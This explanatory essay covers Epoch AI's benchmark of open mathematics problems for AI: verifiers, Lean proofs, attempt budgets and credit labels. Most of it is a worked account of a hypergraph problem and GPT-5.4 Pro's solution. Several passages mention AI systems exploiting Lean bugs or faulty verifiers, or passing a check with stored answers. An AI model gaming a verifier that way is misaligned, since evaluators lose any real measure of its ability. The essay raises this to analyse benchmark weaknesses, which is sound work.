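Epoch AI's call for contributors specified verifiers written as ordinary programs. It ruled out requiring proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, although this would have avoided the need for custom verifiers. Epoch AI gave three reasons in the launch post. Nobody had yet translated the foundations of many fields into Lean. Even where Lean could express a problem, it might lack the concepts needed for the solution. Lean had also seen much less use than ordinary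 programming languages, so it probably still contained obscure bugs that an AI system could exploit.

By July 2026, Epoch AI had become more favourable to Lean. It still worried about bugs and about problems that are hard to express in Lean, but it now put more weight on keeping mathematical ability separate from the ability to write formal proofs. It also expected AI benchmarks to use Lean more, because AI systems had become much better at translating mathematics into it.

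Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, released on 1 September, does require Lean proofs. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that when an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its prose proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. The prose proof could cite a deep theorem that the Lean version had to prove from the beginning. GPT-6 Astra produced valid Lean proofs or disproofs for 5 of the 68 problems over repeated attempts, and the successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Epoch AI wrote that there "surely are" bugs in Lean itself, but expected wrongly accepted proofs to be extremely rare.

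Lean would add little to the Hadamard problem, because the multiplication already shows whether an answer is correct. It would help more with the book graphs, because a proof that the algorithm works for every n would remove any doubt left by a finite test. Lean can also confirm a proof that no counterexample exists, which Epoch's verifiers cannot do. The case against requiring Lean has weakened since January, but it is still reasonable for problems whose solutions might use mathematics that nobody has yet put into Lean.

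### Who can use the verifiers

Anyone with a proposed solution can email it to Epoch AI, which will try to run the verifier promptly. Those who want to run the verifiers themselves must pay, and OpenAI is the only buyer Epoch has named. At launch, Epoch promised not to give any buyer exclusive access.

A verifier is much less useful to a company than the solutions would be, and a check as simple as the Hadamard one is hardly worth buying. Access to the verifier would have been a bigger advantage on the unknotting problem, because that verifier relied on test knots with known unknotting numbers. A buyer who could see the knots and their numbers would have had the answers to the test without having a solution to the problem.

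Access is more useful when a verifier is complicated. A buyer can test many candidate answers without waiting for Epoch AI, and could train a model by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepts its answer. If the verifier has a fault, the model may learn to exploit it instead of solving the problem. To limit the damage, Epoch adds a solution to the total on its main chart only after a mathematician confirms it.

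The agreement requires companies that buy a verifier to report any problem they use it to solve, but the published terms mention no duty to report failures. Outsiders may therefore learn that a company solved a problem without learning how many attempts it made or how many other problems it tried.

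## How attempts are run and solutions recorded

Epoch AI does not give AI systems percentage scores on Open Problems. It retires each problem after its first solution, because later models could look up the published solution and copy it. Models released at different times are therefore tested on different sets of problems, and earlier models had the first chance at the easier problems, so a ranking by score would be unfair to later models.

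Epoch AI called this a "first-to-solve" set-up when it launched the pilot, and encouraged readers to draw conclusions about AI as a whole, for example that AI has solved several Moderately Interesting problems but has not yet produced a Major Advance. Such conclusions don't depend on whether a solution came from Epoch's own tests, a company or a hobbyist.

Epoch does score models on its Erdős problems, which were also open when it chose them. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, models work on those problems without internet access, using an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The models therefore cannot look up new solutions, but a solution may enter the training data of later models. Epoch can then leave that problem out and compare all models on the rest. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, but the training data of every model tested ended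 before the first solution. On Open Problems, models may search the web as a mathematician would, which makes the test more like real research but rules out such comparisons.

### From web apps to standard runs

For the pilot, Epoch AI typed the problems into the web apps of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Plain prompting had often been enough to get record results from models of this kind, so this was a reasonable first try. On the open problems, the models sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped trying. At other times they persisted with optimisation, starting from a rough candidate and improving it step by step, though many of the problems probably needed a new idea. Epoch thought that even a highly optimised, large-scale search would fail to find the M23 polynomial.

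Epoch AI suspected that the models needed much more time and resources, and began building a scaffold for longer attempts. Before it finished the scaffold, Barreto and Price obtained the hypergraph solution in a conversation with GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI reported that several other models later solved the same problem in the finished scaffold.

In the standard runs Epoch AI described in July 2026, a model can run Python, use a command line and search the web, and it can write up to one million tokens per attempt. If its work becomes too long to process at once, it condenses the earlier part and continues. Each model gets four attempts at each problem. Epoch usually tests the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google around the time of their release, and adds other systems as it sees fit.

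Four attempts can easily miss an ability that a model has. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in four is 1 − (1 − p)⁴:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in four |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 94% |

A model that could solve a problem once in ten tries would therefore usually fail all four. The official test on the Erdős problems, which allows one attempt per problem, similarly missed some that a model could sometimes solve. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in that test, according to Epoch AI. It solved three more in extra attempts, most of which had larger budgets. It solved one of these in two of four attempts and each of the others in one of three. Another 172 attempts, covering most of the remaining problems, solved none of them. The whole effort cost more than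 $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official test.

Four failures on an open problem are therefore much better evidence about what a model can do easily than about what it could do with a large budget. Epoch hoped to test this through elicitation experiments, including some that copy the techniques behind well-known AI discoveries, and planned to publish the results.

### From an accepted answer to the headline count

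If the verifier accepts an answer from an AI system, Epoch AI records this on the problem's page. It also tells the contributor and other interested mathematicians, who can help explain the solution. Epoch AI adds the solution to the headline chart on the main page only after a mathematician has confirmed it. On 31 July 2026, when the collection grew to 50 problems, Epoch AI counted three problems as solved by AI.

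Confirming a solution can take weeks. One Solid Result problem asked for a presentation of a group connected with the 2-adic numbers, meaning a list of elements that generate the group and the equations they satisfy. The contributor, David Roe, obtained an answer from Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and David Turturean submitted another from GPT-5.5 Pro on 24 June. The verifier accepted both. On 6 July, Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* described both answers as probably correct but not fully proved. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable at the time, so Roe and Turturean tried to find out whether GPT-5.5 Pro could prove its own answer. By 28 July, they had written up a full proof and Epoch had marked the problem as solved, according to the High Learning Rate newsletter *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (2026). Epoch names Claude Fable 5 as the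 first solver, so it evidently gives priority to the first correct answer, even if the proof comes later.

A solution can also count without going through the verifier. In 1979, Roger Apéry proved that the number ζ(3) = 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … is irrational, meaning it is not a fraction of two whole numbers. He used a recurrence, a rule for computing each term of a sequence from earlier terms, to produce fractions that approach ζ(3) too quickly for ζ(3) to be a fraction itself. Epoch AI's *Apéry-Style Irrationality Proofs via Linear Recurrences* asked for a similar recurrence for ζ(5) or one of four other constants. The verifier was to test the first 650 terms numerically.

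A preprint and a Lean proof have since established that ζ(5) is irrational, but not by Apéry's method. Epoch marked the problem as solved even though there was no recurrence to test. This seems right, because a complete proof is better evidence than a numerical test. It also means that a problem in the collection can be marked as solved without anyone having answered its prompt exactly.

### When a record falls

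Some problems ask for an improvement on an existing record. Epoch AI marks such a problem as solved the first time someone breaks the record, even if the improvement is a simple one that people had overlooked. In that case, it promises to explain this on the problem's page.

Epoch AI's *Littlewood Polynomials with Large Normalized Mahler Measure* is a problem of this type. A Littlewood polynomial has only +1 and −1 as coefficients. Its Mahler measure is the geometric mean of its absolute value over all complex numbers at distance 1 from zero. The normalized Mahler measure is this mean divided by √(n + 1), where n is the polynomial's degree, and is at most 1. For 1 + x, the Mahler measure is 1 and the degree is 1, so the normalized measure is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

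The problem is to find an infinite family of these polynomials, of ever larger degree, for which the number is at least 0.97. *Mahler's problem and Turyn polynomials* (Mossinghoff, 2024) set a record of just over 0.95 for polynomials of large degree. A family that reached 0.96 would beat the record but miss Epoch's target.

If someone reaches 0.97, a natural next target might be 0.98. By default, Epoch would keep testing AI systems on the new target but would not count it as part of the collection. Mathematicians would have had little time to try to beat the new record, so it would be hard to judge the significance of another improvement.

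### Five caveats registered in advance

Along with the pilot, Epoch AI published five reasons why a future solution might be less impressive than it looked. It wanted to state them before any AI system had solved a problem, so that nobody could accuse it of changing its standards afterwards.

One reason is collaboration, in which a model often works out examples and a mathematician then finds the general pattern. On the book graph problem, for example, a model might find colourings for many values of n, and a person might notice the rule behind them. Epoch would treat this as weaker evidence about AI, because the person would have supplied the main idea.

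There may also be prior art, meaning an existing result that already contains most of the solution but was unknown to the mathematicians who tried the problem. Epoch doesn't reduce a model's credit for adapting known results in a new way, since much of mathematical research consists of this. It takes an expert to distinguish such adaptation from prior art. After Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve an Erdős problem in number theory, Terence Tao compared the proof with earlier ones that might have influenced it and found it "rather different", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

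A success may also be due to conventional computing power. A model might write an efficient search program, which an AI company then runs on a supercomputer for a month. Epoch chose problems that brute force seemed unlikely to solve, but nobody had tried brute force on an industrial scale for most of them. As with the Hadamard matrix of order 668, it may be impossible to tell from the answer how much computing went into finding it.

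The list also includes verifier misspecification, which would include a program passing the book graph test with stored colourings. Epoch promised to report such cases and repair the verifier where possible.

Sample bias, unlike the other four, could not be found by examining one solution. AI may be unusually good at problems whose answers a program can check. If so, the number of solved problems in the collection would rise quickly while AI made slower progress on problems that need new theory.

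The five caveats don't mention unreported failures. Adamczewski and Bloom put this reporting bias first in their own list of weaknesses in the evidence about AI and open problems, a list drawn mostly from a lecture by Tao. The omission matters a great deal for judging how often AI succeeds, but not much for judging whether it can solve a given problem at all, since one success is enough to show that.

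### Solved by AI, by humans or by both

Collaboration turned out to be common enough that Epoch changed its labels. Until 16 September 2026, according to Epoch AI, a problem counted as solved by AI only if AI had worked completely autonomously, and otherwise as solved by humans. Epoch now has a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI did not solve autonomously but in which it was instrumental:

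| How the solution came about | Label before 16 September | Label since |
|---|---|---|
| AI solved the problem autonomously | AI | AI |
| People directed AI, which was instrumental | Humans | Human + AI |
| People solved the problem, and AI was not instrumental | Humans | Humans |

Someone still has to prompt a model that works autonomously. The hypergraph problem has the AI label although Barreto and Price obtained the solution.

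Two decisions in August show how hard the old rule was to apply. Epoch was then asking whether the core ideas had unambiguously come from AI, and it relied heavily on what the solvers said. On 11 August, it marked the M23 problem as solved by humans, partly because one of the solvers said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. The next day, it provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, although the report credited three people as well as Claude. Epoch said it would change the label if it learned that the people had contributed significantly to the core mathematical ideas.

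Epoch credited humans when the solvers said the division of labour was unclear, but credited AI when they had not yet described it. The report on the Hadamard matrix came from a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude and benefits when people credit the model. Because Epoch's rule depends on the solvers' own account, such an interest could affect who gets the credit.

With the third label, Epoch no longer has to force joint work into one of two categories, but it still has to judge whether people would have solved the problem without AI. For analyses that allow only two categories, it now recommends counting "human + AI" solutions as AI solutions. Some joint work that used to count for humans therefore counts for AI, and Epoch relabelled several existing solutions in September. A chart that mixes totals from before and after the change would show a jump partly due to the new rule.

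### Failed attempts

Until June 2026, each problem's page had a section showing which AI models Epoch AI had tried on the problem and its warm-up, including failed attempts. On 27 June, Epoch stopped displaying failed attempts but said it would continue to report solutions and notable partial progress. It gave no reason in its changelog.

If a problem is still listed as unsolved, the leading companies' flagship models have probably failed on it, because Epoch says it usually tests those models and records any answer a verifier accepts. But readers can no longer check whether Epoch tested a particular model on a particular problem, or whether a model that failed had at least solved the warm-up. When a new model solves a problem, readers may be unable to tell whether older models had failed on it or Epoch had never tested them on it.

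This makes the collection less useful as the denominator Epoch AI wanted for AI's successes. Anyone can still compare the number of problems solved with the number listed, but they can't see how many attempts there were for each solution. That number can be large. The Decoder reported that a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of only one or two percent.

One reason to hide the failures is that some of the problems may have no solution, and a long list of failed attempts at an impossible problem could make AI look weaker than it is. Epoch could have addressed this with a warning. It does publish failures on the Erdős problems, and reported in its September announcement that four of the first five models had solved none of them.

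## The hypergraph problem before March 2026

The hypergraph problem concerns how large a hypergraph can be without containing a certain pattern. It came out of research on infinite series. In 2019, Will Brian and Paul Larson proved lower and upper bounds on the size, but they did not match. Epoch's problem was to improve the lower bound.

### Hypergraphs and partitions

A hypergraph consists of vertices (its points) and edges (the listed subsets of those points). In an ordinary graph every edge joins two vertices, but an edge of a hypergraph can contain any number. Brian's write-up for Epoch AI gives an example with eight vertices and four edges:

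```
A = {1, 3, 4, 5}
B = {2, 3, 4, 5}
C = {4, 5, 6, 7}
D = {4, 5, 6, 8}
```

To form a partition, choose some of the edges, then take vertices that each lie in exactly one of the chosen edges. The number of vertices taken is the size of the partition. If the chosen edges are A and C, for example, vertices 1 and 3 lie only in A, and 6 and 7 lie only in C. Vertices 4 and 5 lie in both, so they do not count. The largest partition for this choice has size 4. Here are six of the possible choices:

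| Chosen edges | Vertices in exactly one of them | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| A, B | 1, 2 | 2 |
| A, C | 1, 3, 6, 7 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 4 |
| A, C, D | 1, 3, 7, 8 | 4 |
| A, B, C, D | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 4 |

There are 15 ways to choose at least one edge. The other nine are mirror images of those in the table, so this hypergraph has no partition larger than 4.

H(n) is the largest number of vertices a hypergraph can have if every vertex lies in at least one edge and no partition is larger than n. The condition about edges is necessary because vertices outside every edge never count towards a partition, so a hypergraph could have any number of them. The example shows that H(4) is at least 8, and its exact value is 8.

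Epoch calls the problem "Ramsey-style" because Ramsey theory studies patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. Here, a hypergraph with more than H(n) vertices must contain a partition larger than n, however one arranges the edges. But H(n) is not a Ramsey number of the kind in the book graph problem, and the problem does not involve colours. Gobea Alcoba's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem!* confused the two, presenting the result as progress on a Ramsey number for coloured triples of points and calling the number's value a significant open problem. By that article's definition, the number is 3, because a single coloured triple already counts as the pattern.

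### Sending series to infinity

The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … has a finite sum, but only because its positive and negative terms largely cancel. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. Mathematicians call such a series conditionally convergent. A set of positions sends the series to infinity if the terms in those positions add up to infinity or to minus infinity.

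*The Subseries Number*, a set theory paper by Brendle, Brian and Hamkins (2018), led to the question of whether one set of positions can send several series to infinity at once. Brian (2018) proved in *Three conditionally convergent series* that one set is always enough for three series, and gave an example of four series for which no set works. He and his colleagues were surprised that four were enough, because they had expected that only an uncountable collection of series could rule out every set.

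Even three series can require some care. One of Brian's examples is:

```
Position:    1     2     3     4     5     6    ...
Series 1:    1   −1/2   1/3  −1/4   1/5  −1/6   ...
Series 2:    1     0   −1/3    0    1/5    0    ...
Series 3:    0    1/2    0   −1/4    0    1/6   ...
```

The terms of Series 2 at positions 1, 5, 9, … add up to infinity, as do the terms of Series 3 at positions 2, 6, 10, …. But using all of these positions together turns Series 1 into 1 − 1/2 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …, which has a finite sum. One fix is to keep only every tenth of the even positions (2, 42, 82, and so on). The terms of Series 3 at these positions still add up to infinity, but more slowly, so the negative terms in Series 1 no longer cancel the positive ones.

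In *Choosing between incompatible ideals* (2019), Brian and Larson asked how many series from a large collection one set can send to infinity. The paper, which appeared in the *European Journal of Combinatorics* in 2021, treats a more general question about ideals. An ideal is a family of sets that count as small. Every finite set is small, and so are any subset of a small set and the union of any two small sets.

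Each conditionally convergent series gives two ideals. One contains the sets of positions where the positive terms have a finite sum, and the other contains the sets where the negative terms do. The two ideals are incompatible, meaning that the positions can be split into two sets, one from each ideal. A set chooses between the ideals if it belongs to exactly one of them. The terms at the positions in such a set sum to plus or minus infinity, because the terms of one sign have an infinite sum and those of the other sign have a finite sum.

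Brian and Larson proved that, for every n, any large enough collection of incompatible pairs contains n pairs that a single set can choose between. To prove this, they translated the question into one about hypergraphs. In the case of series, each vertex represents a series, and each edge represents a set of positions and contains the series that this set sends to infinity. They used only sets on which no series has both an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part.

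If one combines several of these sets, a series that lies in exactly one of the chosen edges still goes to infinity, because the other sets add only a finite amount to it. A series in two edges may not, since one set may push it towards infinity and the other towards minus infinity. A partition of size m therefore gives m series that a single set sends to infinity. For example, H(3) is 5, so for any six conditionally convergent series, one set can send at least four of them to infinity.

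Upper bounds on H(n) thus give results about series, but lower bounds do not. A larger hypergraph limits how many series this method can guarantee, but a different method might guarantee more. Brian and Larson proved only that a collection must contain at least 2n − 5 series to guarantee n, which is much weaker than their lower bound for hypergraphs. Improving the hypergraph bound, as Epoch's problem asked, would not by itself strengthen this result.

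### The lower bound

Brian and Larson get their lower bound by building a hypergraph out of two smaller ones. For a given n, they take two hypergraphs with no vertices in common, one with no partition larger than n/2 rounded down and the other with no partition larger than n/2 rounded up. They then add n/2 new vertices, again rounded down, and put all of them in every edge of both hypergraphs.

No partition in the result is larger than n. A single edge contains all the new vertices and at most as many old ones as the larger half of n, so the total is at most n. If one chooses two or more edges, the new vertices lie in all of them and do not count. Each original hypergraph then contributes at most its half of n, so the total is again at most n.

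If k_n is the number of vertices obtained in this way, then k₁ = 1 and

k_n = ⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊(n+1)/2⌋,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. H(n) is therefore at least k_n. For n = 15, the calculation is:

```
k₂  = 1 + k₁ + k₁ = 1 +  1 +  1 =  3
k₃  = 1 + k₁ + k₂ = 1 +  1 +  3 =  5
k₄  = 2 + k₂ + k₂ = 2 +  3 +  3 =  8
k₇  = 3 + k₃ + k₄ = 3 +  5 +  8 = 16
k₈  = 4 + k₄ + k₄ = 4 +  8 +  8 = 20
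k₁₅ = 7 + k₇ + k₈ = 7 + 16 + 20 = 43
```

The example with eight vertices is the case n = 4. One half has the edges {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the other has {6, 7} and {6, 8}, and the new vertices are 4 and 5.

The construction is wasteful when all the chosen edges come from the same half, because the new vertices then cancel and the other half contributes nothing. This is why edges A and B gave a partition of size 2 when the limit was 4. A better construction might use the gap to fit in more vertices.

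### The upper bound

A simple argument shows that H(n) is at most n². Edges that are not needed to cover the vertices can be removed one at a time until every remaining edge has at least one vertex to itself. These vertices form a partition, so at most n edges remain. Each edge is also a partition on its own, so it has at most n vertices.

Brian and Larson improved this to n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). Their proof amounts to averaging over all choices of edges. We can assume there are exactly n edges, since empty ones can be added if necessary. For any choice of r edges, at most n vertices lie in exactly one of them, so the average number of such vertices over all choices of r edges is also at most n. The next step is to divide this average by r and add up the results for r = 1, 2, …, n.

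The total is exactly the number of vertices, because each vertex contributes 1. A vertex that lies in all n edges counts only when r = 1, but it counts for every choice of one edge, so it contributes 1. A vertex that lies in one edge counts in a fraction r/n of the choices. Dividing by r leaves 1/n for each of the n values of r, which again adds up to 1. The same is true of every vertex in between. In the example with eight vertices, the calculation is:

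| Edges chosen (r) | Number of choices | Average count | Average divided by r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **8** |

Since no average can be more than n, the number of vertices is at most n/1 + n/2 + … + n/n. For n = 4 this bound is 8⅓, so a hypergraph with nine vertices is impossible and H(4) is 8.

Brian and Larson write the same argument with binomial coefficients. The coefficient C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They count the edges left out, j = n − r, instead of the edges chosen. A vertex that lies in k edges counts when exactly k − 1 of its edges are left out, which happens in k · C(n−k, j−k+1) of the choices. This gives one inequality for each j from 0 to n − 1. They multiply each inequality by 1/C(n−1, j), the reciprocal of an entry in Pascal's triangle, and add them together.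 With these weights, the total for a vertex in k edges is

Σ k · C(n−k, j−k+1) / C(n−1, j) = n, summed over j from k−1 to n−1,

whatever the value of k. The reciprocals make vertices that lie in few edges and vertices that lie in many count equally, so the inequalities combine into a bound on the total number of vertices.

### The gap

For large n, the lower bound grows like ½ n log₂ n, or about 0.72 n ln n, and the upper bound grows like n ln n. The upper bound is then about 1.39 times the lower one, so Brian and Larson had found the rate of growth except for a constant factor.

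They conjectured in section 4 of their paper that H(n) = n ln n + o(n log n), where the last term is an error that becomes negligible compared with n log n as n grows. If the conjecture is true, the upper bound has the correct leading term and the lower bound can be raised to match it.

Epoch's announcement described the solved problem as a conjecture from the 2019 paper that its authors had failed to prove then and in several later attempts. The prompt required less than this conjecture. A solution only had to improve k_n by a fixed factor greater than 1, even if that closed only a small part of the gap. The improvement did have to take effect by n = 15, whereas the conjecture concerns only very large n and does not specify where an improvement should begin.

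### Attempts to improve the bounds

The bounds match for n up to 4. Brian and Larson found H(5) by ruling out a hypergraph with 11 vertices, and H(6) by finding two with 14. Larger values took more work, some of it by students at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, where Brian teaches.

In the master's thesis *Improved Bounds on a Combinatorial Problem*, Page (2021) noticed that k_n seemed to be a stronger bound when n was a power of 2, and looked for a construction that would do better between those powers. The construction writes n as 2^t + m, with m between 2 and 2^t + 1, and arranges the vertices in layers. The top layer has n vertices, each in an edge of its own. Below it are t layers of ⌊n/2⌋ vertices, which lie in more edges with each layer down. Finally, m vertices lie in every edge.

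For n = 20, t and m are both 4. One layer has 20 vertices and the other four have 10 each. The four common vertices bring the total to 64, compared with 60 in the older construction. Each of the 20 edges has 20 vertices, so no single edge exceeds the limit.

| n | k_n | Page's construction | H(n) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 6 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
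| 7 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| 15 | 43 | 43 | Unknown before 2026 | 49 |
| 20 | 60 | 64 | Unknown before 2026 | 71 |

Page's construction could not have solved Epoch's problem. It gives no improvement at n = 15 or at any power of 2. Elsewhere, its improvement shrinks as a fraction of k_n as n grows, so its leading term is still 0.72 n ln n. It shows that k_n is often too low, but not that k_n can be improved by a constant factor.

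According to Brian's write-up, the undergraduate Lauren Ostrea determined H(7) by computer in 2022 for an honours project. Both earlier constructions had given only 16 vertices, but her Java program found a hypergraph with 17 vertices and no partition larger than 7. It then ran overnight to confirm that none exists with 18.

A search of this kind soon becomes impossible. For n = 15, Brian estimated how many hypergraphs with 45 vertices would have to be checked. He assumed 15 edges with 14 or 15 vertices each, as in most of the known small examples. There are about 512 billion possible edges of these sizes, and about 3.3 × 10^163 ways to choose 15 of them. A computer that checked 10^18 hypergraphs a second would need about 10^138 years.

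The estimate counts many hypergraphs more than once, with their vertices numbered differently. But there are only about 1.2 × 10^56 ways to number 45 vertices, so at least 10^107 different hypergraphs remain, which is still far too many to search exhaustively. The estimate is much less relevant to searches limited to hypergraphs with a regular structure, such as Page's layers.

Brian had also corresponded about the problem with Larson and Tristan van der Vlugt. Jörg Brendle had worked on closely related ideas since 2019. According to Brian, they seemed to agree that improving either bound would take a conceptual breakthrough, and they all suspected the lower bound would be easier to improve. The proof of the lower bound was much simpler than that of the upper bound and felt somewhat crude, and the lower bound had already turned out to be too low at n = 6 and n = 7.

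### Three versions and Brian's ratings

Epoch posed the problem in three versions, given on an earlier copy of the problem's page by Epoch AI:

| Version | What the solver had to produce | Status at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | A hypergraph with at least 64 vertices, at most 20 edges and no partition larger than 20 | Known from Page's construction |
| Single challenge | The same with at least 66 vertices | Open |
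| Full problem | An algorithm that, for every n from 15 onwards, gives at least c · k_n vertices for some fixed c greater than 1 | Open |

The limit of 20 edges excludes nothing useful, because a hypergraph with no partition larger than n never needs more than n edges. It also makes answers easy to check, because a computer can go through all 1,048,575 ways to choose one or more of the 20 edges. Each additional edge would roughly double that number, which is one reason not to pose the challenge with a much larger n.

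Brian chose 66 as a compromise. A hypergraph with 65 vertices would have beaten the record by only one, perhaps through a small change that seemed trivial in hindsight, and a target close to the upper bound of 71 might have been impossible. For the full problem, the solver had to submit a Python program that could produce the hypergraph for any n up to 100 within ten minutes on a typical laptop.

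The full problem could be solved without solving the single challenge, even though it was broader. Epoch measured the general algorithm against k_n, which is 60 at n = 20, rather than against Page's 64. The solution found in March 2026 reaches only 65 vertices at n = 20, one fewer than the single challenge required, according to *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a project that translated the solution into Lean.

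Brian rated the problem Moderately Interesting and thought a solution would appear in a standard specialty journal. He estimated that about 10 mathematicians knew the problem well, that 5–10 had made a serious attempt, and that an expert would need 1–3 months to solve it. He also thought a solution was fairly likely to lead to more interesting mathematics, and put the probability that the problem was solvable as stated at 95–99%.

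The problem's known history is less impressive than the number of attempts makes it sound. Brian's write-up names six people, including himself, who worked on the problem or took an interest in it, and two of them were students. The people who knew the problem best had given it real attention, but there were few of them, and it had been open for less than seven years. A solution would therefore be new mathematics, but it would not show that AI could succeed where a large field had failed.

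He had better reason to be confident that a solution existed. He and Larson had conjectured a much larger improvement than the one Epoch requested, and the known construction clearly wasted space. The main doubt was whether an improvement would take effect as early as n = 15, where the algorithm had to produce at least 44 vertices and the upper bound was 49.

The first models Epoch tried generally solved the warm-ups, but Epoch listed all three versions of this problem as unsolved by GPT-5.2 Pro and the full problem as unsolved by Gemini 3 Deep Think. GPT-5.2 Pro had thus failed to reproduce a construction already available in a master's thesis.

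## GPT-5.4 Pro's construction, step by step

GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem by building hypergraphs from more parts than Brian and Larson had used. Brian and Larson's construction joins two smaller hypergraphs and adds vertices that lie in every edge of both. In the transcript that Epoch AI published, the model's first answer joins four smaller hypergraphs, and some of the added vertices lie in the edges of only two or three of them. This construction beats k_n by a factor of at least 57/56 for every n from 15 onwards, which was enough to solve the problem. In a later answer in the same conversation, the model allows any number of parts and proves Brian and Larson's conjecture that H(n) grows like n ln n.

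### The substitution lemma

Both answers depend on a rule for combining hypergraphs, which GPT-5.4 Pro called a substitution lemma. The rule starts with several hypergraphs, or blocks, that share no vertices or edges. Each block has a limit, a number that no partition of it exceeds. New vertices are then added to connect the blocks, with each new vertex placed in every edge of two or more blocks chosen for that vertex.

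Here is a small example with three blocks, each with two edges and a limit of 2:

```
                Own vertices     Added vertices
Block 1:   A       1, 3          10, 11,     13, 14
           B       2, 3          10, 11,     13, 14
Block 2:   C       4, 6          10,     12, 13, 14
           D       5, 6          10,     12, 13, 14
Block 3:   E       7, 9              11, 12, 13, 14
           F       8, 9              11, 12, 13, 14
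```

Vertex 10 connects blocks 1 and 2, vertex 11 connects blocks 1 and 3, and vertex 12 connects blocks 2 and 3. Vertices 13 and 14 connect all three. The limits add up to 6, and the aim is to have no partition larger than that.

A vertex counts towards a partition if it lies in exactly one chosen edge. If one chooses A and C, the blocks' own vertices 1, 3, 4 and 6 count. So do vertex 11, which lies in A but not C, and vertex 12, which lies in C but not A. The other added vertices lie in both edges, so the total is 6. Adding B removes vertices 3 and 11 from the count, because both lie in A and B, and adds vertex 2, so the total falls to 5.

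To prove that a partition can never be too large, one can sort the blocks by how many of their edges are in the choice:

| Type of block | Chosen edges | Own vertices that count | Added vertices in the block's edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | None | None | May count, if they lie in one chosen edge elsewhere |
| Single | One | At most the block's limit | Count only if all their other blocks are idle |
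| Crowded | Two or more | At most the block's limit | Never count |

Added vertices never count in a crowded block because each lies in every edge of the block, and so in at least two chosen edges. Each single or crowded block's own vertices stay within its limit. Idle blocks contribute no vertices of their own, so their limits can be used for added vertices.

The lemma's condition is therefore that the number of added vertices that count never exceeds the combined limits of the idle blocks. When this holds, no partition is larger than the sum of all the limits. GPT-5.4 Pro called an arrangement that meets this condition a frame.

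The condition depends only on which blocks are idle, single or crowded, so four blocks give at most 3⁴ = 81 cases to check, however many edges they contain. One can also replace the hypergraph inside a block with any other that respects the same limit, including one built by the same method. A good arrangement of a few blocks therefore produces arbitrarily large hypergraphs.

The simplest arrangement has two blocks, with limits a and b, where a is no larger than b. It adds a vertices to every edge of both blocks. These vertices count only when one block is single and the other is idle, and the idle block's limit is at least a, so the condition holds. This gives

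H(a + b) ≥ H(a) + H(b) + a.

Setting a to n/2 rounded down and b to n/2 rounded up, then splitting the blocks the same way, gives exactly k_n. The three-block example does better, reaching the true value of H(6) with 14 vertices, while k₆ is 13.

### Four blocks

The gain from using four blocks is easiest to see at n = 12. Halving 12 twice gives four blocks with a limit of 3 each. The old construction adds 12 vertices to these blocks: six in all four, three in blocks 1 and 2, and three in blocks 3 and 4. If one chooses a single edge in block 1 and another in block 3, up to 12 vertices count. But if the two edges are in blocks 1 and 2, at most 6 count, because every added vertex lies in both blocks or in neither. Half of the limit of 12 then goes unused.

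GPT-5.4 Pro's arrangement treats all four blocks alike. It adds one vertex for each of the 6 pairs of blocks, one for each of the 4 sets of three blocks, and three that lie in all four blocks. That makes 13 added vertices instead of 12. The table shows how many vertices can count when each block has at most one chosen edge:

| Single blocks | Own vertices (at most) | Pair vertices | Triple vertices | Vertices in all four | Total |
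|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

For example, suppose blocks 1 and 2 are single and the other two are idle. A pair vertex counts if its pair contains exactly one of blocks 1 and 2, which is true of four of the six pairs. A triple vertex counts if its triple contains blocks 3 and 4 and one of blocks 1 and 2, which is true of two triples. With the six own vertices, the total is 12. The arrangement uses the whole limit for each of these choices, and any two blocks now behave the same way.

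The totals are no larger when some blocks are crowded:

| Crowded blocks | Single blocks | Idle blocks | Own vertices (at most) | Added vertices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

If no block is idle or no block is single, no added vertex can count, and at most 12 own vertices do. This completes the check.

The largest hypergraph for a limit of 3 has 5 vertices. Four of these and the 13 added vertices make 33, one more than k₁₂. One extra vertex would be trivial on its own, but the same gain is available every time one splits a large hypergraph into four, which turns it into a constant-factor improvement.

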